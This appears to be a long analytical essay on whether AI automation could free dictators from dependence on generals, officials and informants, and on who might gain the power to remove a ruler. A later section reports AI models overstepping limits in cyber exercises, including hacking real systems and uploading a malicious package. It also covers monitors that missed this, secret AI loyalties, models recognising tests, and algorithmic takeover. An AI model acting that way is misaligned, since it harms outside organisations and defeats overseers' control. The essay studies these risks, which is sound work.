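*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that needs no ambitious leader. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse particular orders. If the government antagonizes them too much, they can also overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automation would weaken both restraints on the government. If the government could control its AI officials, they would not take bribes, build followings of their own or object on principle. Governments would have many other reasons to adopt them, such as saving money and keeping up with rival states.

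MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that such loyalty might last, because a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Al-Mutasim could not preserve the loyalty of his Turkish soldiers for his son in this way.

*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) focuses more on ordinary citizens. Rulers extended the vote partly because they needed mass armies and educated workers, and automation could end both needs. The paper lists a military advantage that makes coups less likely as one way AI could strengthen autocrats, but it discusses revolts much more. Coups and revolts are different dangers, since a ruler could stop needing conscripts and still need generals. Von Knebel cautions that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data.

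### How much a ruler would have to automate

A ruler would not have to replace everyone with AI. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening, so a partly automated army could be enough to seize power. Such an army could also be enough to keep power.

Boix and Svolik's arithmetic gives an idea of how much automation that might take. In the earlier example, a government needs 60 percent of the country's political power behind it, so allies could no longer threaten to replace a ruler once his own share passed 40 percent. If machines took him just past that point, he would be safe from being replaced by his allies, but he would still need the support of allies with nearly a fifth of the country's power to govern.

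This calculation is weak because it treats power as a single quantity. Automating 40 percent of the armoured brigades around the capital might make a ruler much harder to overthrow, but automating 40 percent of the tax office would not. So the second premise needs a separate test for each kind of work insiders do.

### Administration

The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious programmes for automating office work. It aims to move 50 percent of government operations, services and tasks to agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) within two years. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026) reports that the plan covers strategy and policy as well as routine services. The cabinet unveiled a platform for the federal government in late November, according to *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest,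 most efficient government'* (The National, 2026). *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the programme has 17 partners.

The 50 percent figure is only a target, and giving AI half of the tasks would not mean replacing half of the officials. Ata (2026) reports in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* that the government is training more than 80,000 employees to work with AI agents, which would be an odd investment if it meant to dismiss them soon. Al Naqbi (2026) says in *We need AI to make government more human, not less* that Abu Dhabi's version will free employees for more complex human tasks. Officials would probably offer this reassurance whatever they intended, but nothing in the programme suggests that it is meant to protect rulers from their own ministers.

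Even if AI could do all of insiders' work, a ruler would still need some of them for the support they bring. A ruler may keep a minister who does very little work because a province, a tribe or a group of rich families follows him. The UAE, for example, is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruler, and it would still need those rulers' consent if software drafted every federal law.

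Automation would help a ruler most against insiders whose main asset is competence. Egorov and Sonin note that a ruler who hires able officials runs a greater risk of betrayal, while one who hires for loyalty gets worse government. With AI, a ruler could appoint mediocre relatives and still have the budget done properly. That would be a considerable gain, although budget officials have rarely overthrown rulers.

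### Information

Governments already use AI to do some of informants' work. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can identify known people in controlled settings, filter messages that contain predictable cues and sort leads for human reviewers. The Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019.

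Rulers also need to know what is going wrong, and advisers who depend on a ruler's favour tend to keep bad news from him. Von Knebel thinks AI could help by letting autocracies process huge amounts of information centrally, which Soviet planners never managed. Anastasopoulos and Lian are much more doubtful, because a lot of the data comes from officials, who hide incidents when their superiors reward calm and invent threats when their superiors reward vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also exaggerate how well they work.

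In 2022, for instance, customers of several rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan could not withdraw their money and planned to protest. Local officials reportedly switched the customers' covid health codes to red, which barred them from travelling. The system had a simple purpose and the backing of some of China's largest technology companies, yet local officials could still falsify its data for their own ends.

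Which view is right probably depends on where the data come from. Satellite photographs of crops and records of bank transfers reach the capital without going through a governor. An AI adviser has no career to protect, so it might report this information more frankly than a minister would. But the ruler still depends on people in a garrison for reports of its mood.

People also have to decide how suspicious someone must look before the system raises an alarm. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. With a low threshold, the state catches more opponents but also punishes more innocent people, who then have a grievance, while with a high threshold it misses real threats. They argue that China swings from one error to the other. Local officials enforced covid rules rigidly for almost three years, protests broke out in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing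 abruptly relaxed the rules. Better software can reduce both errors, but someone still has to choose between them, and that person influences whom the state treats as an enemy.

### Force

Using force is the hardest of the insiders' jobs to automate and the most important for a ruler's survival. The best evidence on what machines can do comes from Ukraine, which is automating because it is short of soldiers, not because its leaders fear their generals.

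Ground robots in Ukraine carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026) reports that in the units that use them most, about 19 of every 20 tasks are supply or evacuation, and few are combat. It draws on government data and on *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026).

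Combat use is growing too. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported in February that machines increasingly held the front line. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, describes an attack in which the robots lost to Russian drones, but thinks a later attempt might get through. ForUA's Ukrainian-language report *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (2026), which relays an article in *Forbes*, projects that robots could eventually take over up to a third of infantry's work at the front, which would leave at least two thirds to people.

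Each machine also needs many people to support it. Farr advises other armies to invest in common standards, communication links and repair capacity before they buy armed robots. A soldier who steers a robot by radio is safer than he would be at the front, but he is still in the army and can still refuse an order.

Putting down an uprising also takes different skills from holding a trench. Police have to search buildings, arrest particular people, guard prisoners and stand at road junctions for weeks. A drone can kill people in a square far more easily than it can arrest them. Iran had installed AI cameras to enforce its dress code, but they didn't end women's defiance or keep the crowds at home in January 2026. The regime relied on men who were willing to shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute its survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, and they put the possible death toll above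 30,000, about ten times the number of names the government has published.

Davidson and colleagues assume much more capable machines, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to under $1, but acknowledge that robots must first get far better at physical work. The AI they had in mind was far beyond anything available when they wrote in April 2025. Models have since become much better at desk work, so the gap is now widest in physical work. Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace everyone in defence in the near term.

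Partial automation could still let a much smaller community staff a guard drawn from the ruler's own relatives and tribe, an old method of coup-proofing. Quinlivan calculated that filling the lower ranks of one division takes a community of more than 70,000. If machines did nine tenths of those jobs, about 7,000 would be enough. Saddam Hussein's tribe of 20,000, much too small to fill one division, could then have filled nearly three.

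The same reasoning applies to crowds. If clearing a capital takes 10,000 soldiers, and one operator can direct ten machines, each doing the work of one soldier, the ruler needs only 1,000 people he can trust, and he might find that many among his relatives. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that AI would reduce the number of people a ruler depends on long before it reduced that number to zero, and that each remaining person would matter more.

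### Watching insiders instead of replacing them

A ruler who can't replace his generals might use AI to watch them. He would need them as much as before, but they would find it harder to turn against him. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that better surveillance could expose a group plotting a coup.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that prediction fails when threats are rare. They imagine a 99 percent accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If that means it catches 99 percent of the real threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a real threat. The police can either pursue everyone flagged, which wastes effort and makes enemies, or ignore the alarms.

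The analysis covers whole populations. Insiders are a much smaller group, and plotters may be far more common among them in a shaky regime. The table applies the same accuracy to both groups.

| People watched | Real plotters | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 citizens | 10 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 500 insiders | 10 | about 10 | about 5 | 67% |
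| 500 insiders | 1 | about 1 | about 5 | 17% |
| 500 insiders | none | none | 5 | 0% |

If ten of 500 insiders are plotting, a ruler gets about fifteen names, and two thirds of those people are guilty. A few trusted investigators could look into all of them. The objection that defeats mass prediction is therefore much weaker against surveillance of the elite, which matters most for coups.

The 99 percent accuracy figure is only an illustration, and probably too high for this purpose. Anastasopoulos and Lian distinguish between confirming who a known suspect is, which AI does well, and judging which of many people is a risk. The regime already has every general on file, but recognizing a general's face does not reveal what he intends. Developers also have few examples to learn from, because most countries have had only a handful of coup attempts, and plotters in one decade may behave quite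 differently from those in another. At 90 percent accuracy, the system would flag nine of the ten plotters along with 49 loyal insiders, so fewer than one in six of the people flagged would be plotters.

False alarms are also more dangerous among insiders than among citizens, because a wrongly accused brigade commander has troops he could turn against the ruler. If the system checked everyone once a month and its errors were independent, a loyal insider would have an 11 percent chance of being falsely accused within a year and about a 70 percent chance within ten. In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, because a general hiding an affair or a bribe would look suspicious every month. If the ruler arrests everyone flagged, loyalty no longer protects insiders, and Bove and Rivera's reasoning about purges suggests that some will decide they have little to lose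 by plotting.

### How plotters would adapt

Surveillance makes recruiting plotters riskier. If each plotter has a 20 percent chance of exposure and one exposure ruins the plot, a group of ten stays secret about 11 percent of the time and a group of three about half the time. Plotters would therefore want fewer partners and less time between the first conversation and the coup. This favours senior officers, who already command troops and have ordinary reasons to meet. Surveillance would probably hinder junior officers most, because they have to win over many units.

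AI surveillance might prevent many plots but do little about refusals during an uprising, because some defections need no conspiracy. An army commander who refuses to fire on a crowd may have decided that morning, so there was no earlier plan for a computer to find. Insiders can also coordinate without sending messages when they all see the same thing, such as a lost battle or a ruler who looks ill on television, because each can guess what the others are thinking.

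Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how ordinary people evade surveillance once they learn what it looks for. They leave their phones at home, speak in code or go back to meeting in person, so a model trained on last year's behaviour predicts this year's poorly. Insiders can do the same with better help. Some of them know how the system works because they bought it or run it, and they can use it against each other. A security chief could lower the threshold for flagging a rival and raise it for a friend, much as the officials in Henan changed the health codes. Nazim Kzar nearly overthrew Iraq's government in 1973 while he was head of its security service.

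Inside knowledge also weakens what Anastasopoulos and Lian call the panopticon bluff. People who believe that the state sees everything censor themselves, even if it sees little. A deputy interior minister who reads the monthly list of false alarms can test that belief more easily than a student in the provinces can.

Fear would still keep many insiders obedient. But officers who dare not complain to one another all look loyal, so the ruler cannot tell, even with his software, how many are waiting for a chance to leave.

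### Whether insiders would wait to be replaced

Insiders who expect to be replaced have a reason to move against the ruler while they still can. The janissaries killed Osman II because they suspected him of planning a new army, and De Bruin found that creating a rival force raises the odds of a coup attempt the following year. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that countries may similarly attack a rival before it gains an overwhelming advantage. They do not apply this to insiders, but generals who watch a ruler build an automated guard have much the same reason to strike early.

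An insider can't expect future rewards from a ruler who is about to replace him with machines, just as he can't from a ruler who is about to die. In the earlier example based on Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory, a healthy ruler could keep a coalition member loyal for about 1.1, because the member also expected another 9 in later years. If machines will soon do the member's job, he no longer expects that 9, so the ruler has to match the challenger's full offer of 10, which takes all his revenue. The challenger would inherit the machines and might discard his helpers too, but he would have paid them by then.

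The price of loyalty falls if insiders hope to be among the few whom the ruler keeps. A member who sees an even chance of keeping his place will stay for a payment of about 5.5, and one who is 90 percent sure will stay for about 2. A ruler who meant to replace all ten could buy their loyalty cheaply if he convinced each one that he would be kept. They might well believe him, since powerful people tend to think themselves hard to replace.

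The speed of the change also matters. Suppose control of the state is worth 900 to the insiders over the years, and a coup has a 40 percent chance of success today but none once the automated guard is complete. A coup today is then worth 360 to them. The ruler's revenue is 100 a year.

- If he completes the guard within a year, he would have to pay them 360 now to keep them quiet. He can't, and a promise to pay later is worthless because they will have no means of enforcing it.
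- If he spreads the work over eight years, their chance of success drops by five percentage points a year. Each drop costs them 45, which he can pay as he goes.
- The fastest pace he can afford is four years, at 90 a year. Over three years he would owe them 120 a year.

The numbers are invented, and the example ignores the punishment for a failed coup, which would make the insiders more patient. But it explains why a gradual change is safer than a sudden one, even when everybody can see where it leads. The ruler compensates insiders for each loss of power when it happens, so they don't have to trust him. The example also suggests that very rapid progress in AI would be dangerous for a ruler who tried to use all of it at once.

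Many insiders would not see that adopting AI could make them unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which ministries and armies adopt AI for ordinary reasons, and no single purchase looks like a threat. In Svolik's account, insiders let a single dismissal pass for much the same reason. Objecting is even harder during a war. Ukrainian generals have good reason to welcome robots that keep soldiers alive, and generals in a dictatorship at war would have the same reason.

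Generals might even lead the shift from conscripts to machines, since they would no longer have to worry that their battalions will disobey. The danger to them comes later, when the ruler moves command of the machines from their headquarters to his own office. An insider who understood this could resist without staging a coup, by raising objections that would sound reasonable and often be so. He could delay the purchase, demand more safety tests, or insist that every order to fire pass through a human officer.

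A ruler who managed to replace his insiders with AI would still face the people he had replaced. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because it will leave them with growing numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens. Dismissed officers can be especially dangerous, as the United States learned after it disbanded Iraq's army in 2003. But they no longer command troops, so they are more dangerous as rebels than as coup plotters. The ruler would have exchanged some risk of a coup for some risk of an insurgency, and given how dictators have fallen in the past, most would welcome that trade.

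The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a patient ruler with money to spend and doubtful for one in a hurry. A ruler in a hurry might try to reassure his insiders with a binding guarantee. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could let countries make unbreakable commitments to each other, for example by building a treaty's limits into their automated armies. A ruler could in principle do the same at home, with an automated guard designed to protect his generals' positions and pensions as well as his own position. The generals would then have less reason to strike first, which would support the fourth premise. But the machines would no longer obey the ruler alone, so the third premise would no longer hold.

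## Where the power to remove a ruler could move

Relocation is the outcome in which the power to remove a ruler passes to other people or systems instead of disappearing. A ruler who gave his generals an automated guard that also protected them would be deliberately dividing control of it. A ruler who meant to keep sole control could still lose it, because he depends on other people to supply and maintain the machines, and he will eventually die. Anyone who could shut the machines down or turn them against him would have the power his generals used to have.

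### Engineers and inspectors

An automated army still needs people to train its models, install updates and decide whose orders it accepts. If these workers went on strike, the machines would keep running for a while, giving the ruler time to find replacements. The workers would be much more dangerous to the ruler if they changed who could command the machines, because the army could then switch sides within minutes.

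Seizing power through military AI could be easier than an ordinary coup. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson relies on Singh's theory that plotters win by convincing the army that everyone else has already joined. Engineers would not have to convince the machines, and they might not need to control most of them. Davidson thinks a tenth of the force would be enough if it secretly obeyed a plotter and the rest did nothing during the crisis.

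Davidson and his coauthors at the research group Forethought say an AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve the government or the law but really serves somebody else. They think the heads of AI projects are most likely to create such loyalties, although officials and foreign adversaries might too. If the system helped build its successors, the loyalty could pass to them, so a ruler could not get rid of it just by ordering a newer model.

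A plotter who works this way also needs fewer partners. If each plotter again has a 20 percent chance of exposure, an engineer working alone goes undetected 80 percent of the time. The ruler could force plotters to recruit again by requiring several people to approve every change and having rival teams check each other's work, much as Saddam Hussein had his security agencies watch one another.

He would also have to pay these people well, because few others could replace them. In selectorate theory, if he needs ten engineers and only twenty people in the country understand the system, keeping their loyalty costs him half his revenue. Training more engineers would lower that cost, and so would AI that did most of the engineering.

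Inspectors could look for hidden loyalties in an AI system, but the ruler would have to trust the inspectors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, says that outsiders who check an advanced model should have expertise in testing and independence from the developer. It has begun to give one team access similar to an employee's. In a dictatorship, an inspector with that much skill and access could sabotage the system himself. If he depends on the ruler's favour, he has the usual reason to hide bad news, and if he doesn't, the ruler has one more powerful person to worry about.

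At first, though, people like this may strengthen a ruler. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire 2026) gives the example of China, where Xi Jinping has put one of his closest allies in charge of the commission that oversees science and technology. The state promotes AI companies that share Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. If the industry produces a new elite whose success depends on Xi, he could use its support against established insiders. Kaire doesn't think anyone knows yet how far this goes. Soldiers bought by a ruler also began as his own men, and they often caused trouble under his heir.

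### Companies and foreign governments

Few dictators could build advanced AI at home, so most would depend on foreign suppliers. In October 2026 China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology. The controls would not cover online access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

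If the draft takes effect, a foreign ruler who wants to run a restricted Chinese model on his own servers will need Beijing's permission. He could use the model over the internet without permission, but the company that runs it could cut him off at any time. An open-source model is safer for him because nobody can take back a copy he has downloaded, though he may have to repair and update it himself.

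A ruler might not get permission for the AI systems he wants most. China's draft export controls would ban the export of core technology for AI agents that serve national defence and core government affairs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, presents the controls as protection for China's own security. The draft would give Beijing power over a foreign ruler whose ministries ran on Chinese systems, though nothing in it suggests that Beijing designed it for that purpose.

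American controls on advanced chips work more slowly. They have so far helped to keep American AI companies in the lead, as AsiaOne notes, but Chinese companies have found ways to narrow the gap. How much leverage a supplier has depends a lot on how soon the ruler would feel the loss:

| What the supplier withholds | When the ruler feels it | What he could do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | At once | Run a copy on his own servers |
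| Updates and repairs | Over weeks or months | Train his own engineers |
| New chips | Over years, as old ones fail or fall behind | Stockpile, smuggle or manufacture them |
| Electricity from abroad | At once, apart from batteries and generators | Build his own power stations |

Only a cut-off that takes effect immediately would help plotters much during a coup, but slower ones would still matter to insiders judging whether the ruler would stay in power.

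Companies can also choose to refuse customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of Anthropic's costlier decisions, which include not selling to companies based in China and a clash with the US Department of War over Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company inside a dictatorship would find it much harder to hold out, because the ruler could arrest its owners and take over its data centres, though he would still need its engineers.

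A supplier might also seize power instead of withholding a service. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says arms manufacturers don't stage coups because they need soldiers to use the weapons, and because an army buys from several companies, which would all have to collude. If one company supplied the AI for a fully automated army, neither obstacle would remain. Davidson and his coauthors therefore advise governments to buy military AI from several providers. Their advice is meant for democracies, but a dictator could follow it too.

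A ruler in a third country could also play Washington and Beijing against each other. The two governments opened a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, with a channel for reporting incidents, but that falls far short of an agreement on which dictators to cut off. However, a ruler can't replace a whole army's software in the middle of an uprising, so a foreign government that wanted him gone would only have to choose the right time, as the Russians in Niger could.

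### The machines themselves

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that an "algorithmic takeover" is far more likely than a robot rebellion, and that it could happen more easily in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy. It would only require the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough. He calls dictators probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". SuperSummary's study guide to his 2024 book *Nexus* explains that subordinates have sometimes isolated and controlled a ruler, and that an AI system could do the same if it dominated the information that reached him. The ruler could not control it through fear and punishment, as rulers do with people.

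Sejanus, commander of the Praetorian Guard, had this kind of hold over the Roman emperor Tiberius. After Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri, Sejanus controlled much of what he heard from Rome. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius learned in the year 31 that Sejanus was plotting against him from a letter that Antonia, Tiberius's sister-in-law, sent by a trusted slave. A ruler who relied on AI for information would also need a source outside it, probably people.

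*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as democracies to losing control of AI that acts on its own. Sanctions have no effect on such AI, and it becomes harder to withdraw as governments build it into their basic work. The article compares the problem to pollution, which crosses the borders of even the most autocratic country. The comparison seems too strong, since a government can switch off a data centre but can't stop pollution from blowing in. But a ruler whose army ran on the AI would disarm himself by switching it off, so he might leave it on even after he began to distrust it.

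Several accidents in 2026 provide evidence on whether AI systems stay within their orders. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still took harmful actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

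The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in its own tests, which deliberately connected the model to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

None of the four incidents looks much like a general changing sides. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with each other, tried to hide what they had done or had any goal beyond the task. They pursued the task recklessly and read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. A security system that hunted for plotters in the same way might arrest a loyal brigade commander and start the mutiny it was supposed to prevent, so the ruler could fall even though no machine had defected.

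A ruler could not rely on a second AI system to catch such mistakes either. Anthropic found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Newer blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of anything this serious.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's own estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the report itself.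 A ruler would want stronger assurance before he handed over his army, because the systems he handed it to would be more capable and he could not rely on their limitations for safety.

Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that a ruler would be unwise to put an AI he knows is unreliable in charge of a robot army, and that the ruler in real danger is one who wrongly believes his AI is loyal. That ruler could stage a successful coup, remove every human check on his power, and then lose everything to the AI.

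### Copies that fail together

Officers who want to defect have to find out what their colleagues will do, and this protects many rulers. Copies of one AI model would not have this problem, because whatever made one copy refuse an order would probably make the others refuse it too.

Suppose each of ten commanders has a 5 percent chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, and they decide independently. The chance that six or more refuse is about three in a million. If ten units instead run copies of the same AI model, and there is a 5 percent chance that something about the order triggers a refusal, all ten refuse 5 percent of the time. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are far from independent, but they need time and signals to coordinate.

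A ruler could reduce this danger by using three unrelated models. If he falls only when at least two fail at once, his risk drops from 5 percent with a single model to about 0.7 percent. But if any one of them could remove him while the others do nothing, the risk rises to about 14 percent.

Several systems, like rival armies, therefore help only if they will fight each other. That readiness to fight would bring a new danger, since a false alarm could start a battle in the capital. The three models might also share weaknesses, particularly if their developers trained them on similar data or copied each other's methods. In that case, the 0.7 percent would be too low.

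### Heirs and doctors

Even if a ruler's machines obey perfectly, someone has to be chosen to command them after he dies. Naming an heir has long been risky. In Tunisia, Habib Bourguiba was deposed in 1987 by his designated successor. Automation would give an heir far more to gain from the ruler's early death, because he would inherit all of the state's force at once. Bashar al-Assad still had to keep his father's coalition on his side, but the heir to an automated state might need only a cook or a bodyguard to help him kill the ruler.

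The ruler could order the machines to pass control to the heir only after a natural death, but someone would have to certify the cause. A system that obeys only the ruler would also need a rule for deciding when he is too ill to give orders. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali removed Bourguiba in 1987 using a statement from seven doctors that the 84-year-old president could no longer govern. In an automated regime, plotters might need only a statement like that to carry out a coup.

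People close to the ruler could also hide his death and keep giving orders in his name. When Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died during the crusade of 1249, his widow, Shajar al-Durr, concealed it and had orders issued over a forged signature until his son arrived. Software that imitates faces and voices would make this easier on video. The ruler could protect himself by requiring orders to carry codes that only he knew, but then nobody could command the army if he died suddenly.

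Davidson and his coauthors raise the possibility that coup leaders could extend their hold on power beyond their deaths, perhaps indefinitely, by setting AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals. Heirs would then have no succession to scheme over, and a ruler's death would no longer be a chance for the regime to change. But no set of instructions covers everything, so whoever interpreted the dead ruler's wishes in a new crisis would in effect be ruling, whether that was his family, a committee of engineers or the AI itself.

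### When there might be nobody left to defect

A ruler might no longer be vulnerable to any of these defections if he had his own chips and power stations, several independent AI systems, and good evidence that all of them obeyed him. The United States and China come closest to having the chips and power, although American companies still depend heavily on chip factories in Taiwan. In a country that had both, AI could also do the engineering, and a ruler could then dismiss his engineers as well as his generals.

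Such a ruler could also test his machines in ways that nobody can test a general, who faces a real coup perhaps once in his career. The ruler could put copies of a model through a million invented coups. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for incidents like the four it had found. It could also return to a chosen moment in an incident, change the evidence in front of the model and see whether it acted differently.

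The results are improving too. In a simulated version of one of these exercises, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. That is still too high for a ruler to accept, but the exercise was designed to provoke harmful behavior, and the rate is falling, as he would want.

A ruler does not need to be certain that an automated guard will never fail him, because the alternative is to rely on people. Even monarchs, who are much safer than military rulers, have had about a 5 percent chance of losing office in any given year. If the guard had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the ruler would have an even chance of going 69 years without a failure, and he would probably die of old age first.

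The evidence of obedience is the weak point, because nobody knows how to show that the figure is 1 percent rather than 10. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test scores, but training may have taught the models to do well on those particular tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises tests can behave well in every simulated coup and still act differently in a real one.

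These are gaps in present methods, and they could close. The evidence does not rule out a ruler whom nobody could remove, and the most powerful countries are the best placed to produce one. Obtaining the supplies alone would be beyond most dictators, so in their countries the power to remove a ruler is more likely to move than to disappear.

### Who would open the regime

An engineer, a foreign government or an heir might be able to remove a ruler, but opening a regime takes more than removing its ruler. O'Donnell and Schmitter's softliners negotiated because they feared a split in the army and worried about their own future outside office. The opposition needed someone in the regime who could promise that the troops would stay in their barracks and keep that promise.

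Obedient machines would remove much of this pressure. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because discontent was so widespread. The government needed the cooperation of the people who were discontented, and he suggests that sufficiently powerful AI could have replaced them. Anyone who took over an automated army would be as safe as the old ruler had been and would have as little reason to negotiate, so the most likely result is close to a reshuffling coup.

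Engineers have an advantage as reformers because they have less to fear from democracy than a secret policeman does. They could go back to well-paid work after a change of government, much as Geddes's officers could return to the barracks. They could also offer an opposition control of the machines. But they have no party or followers, and opposition leaders may never have heard of them. To work with the opposition, they would have to trust strangers with their lives when they could instead keep the army for themselves.

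Foreign governments that supply a regime can demand elections in return for continued service, much as Western governments did with aid and recognition after the Cold War. But a grateful new dictator may serve a supplier's interests better than an unpredictable electorate would. The supplier also can't negotiate in the regime's place, because its officials won't have to live in the country afterwards.

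Davidson and his coauthors want developers to build AI systems that follow the law and refuse to assist coups. If suppliers in democracies sold military AI only on those terms, a ruler who ordered a massacre might be refused, as Ben Ali was by his soldiers in 2011. Democracy has usually followed when an army refused to put down an uprising, but the negotiations that followed were between people. A machine has no career to save and no reason to fear prison, so it has nothing of its own to bargain for. A dictator could also make the massacre legal, since he writes the laws, or buy AI from a supplier with looser terms.

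An heir might choose to democratize. Francisco Franco named Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, and after 1975 the king used his inherited powers to help Spain become a democracy. He had reasons beyond his own beliefs, including strikes and a divided elite. An heir with an automated army would face less of this pressure, so the outcome would depend more on his character. The ruler who chose him would have tried hard to avoid picking a democrat.

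A negotiated opening probably has the best chance where control is divided among several groups inside the country, none of which can rule alone. For example, the heads of two AI companies and what remains of the army command might each control some of the machines. They would all have property and families to protect, and reason to fear one another. That would give them a motive to accept courts and elections that bind everyone, much as European kings and lords came to bargain because they needed each other.

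The ruler and the AI magnates might also settle their differences in a way that harms everyone else. Kaire argues that a dictator who faces strong elites often reassures them by repressing outsiders, as Mexico's presidents did when economic reform threatened the party elite's influence. AI magnates strong enough to frighten a ruler could demand the same repression. The opposition would then need its own leverage, such as the ability to withhold work that machines still could not do.
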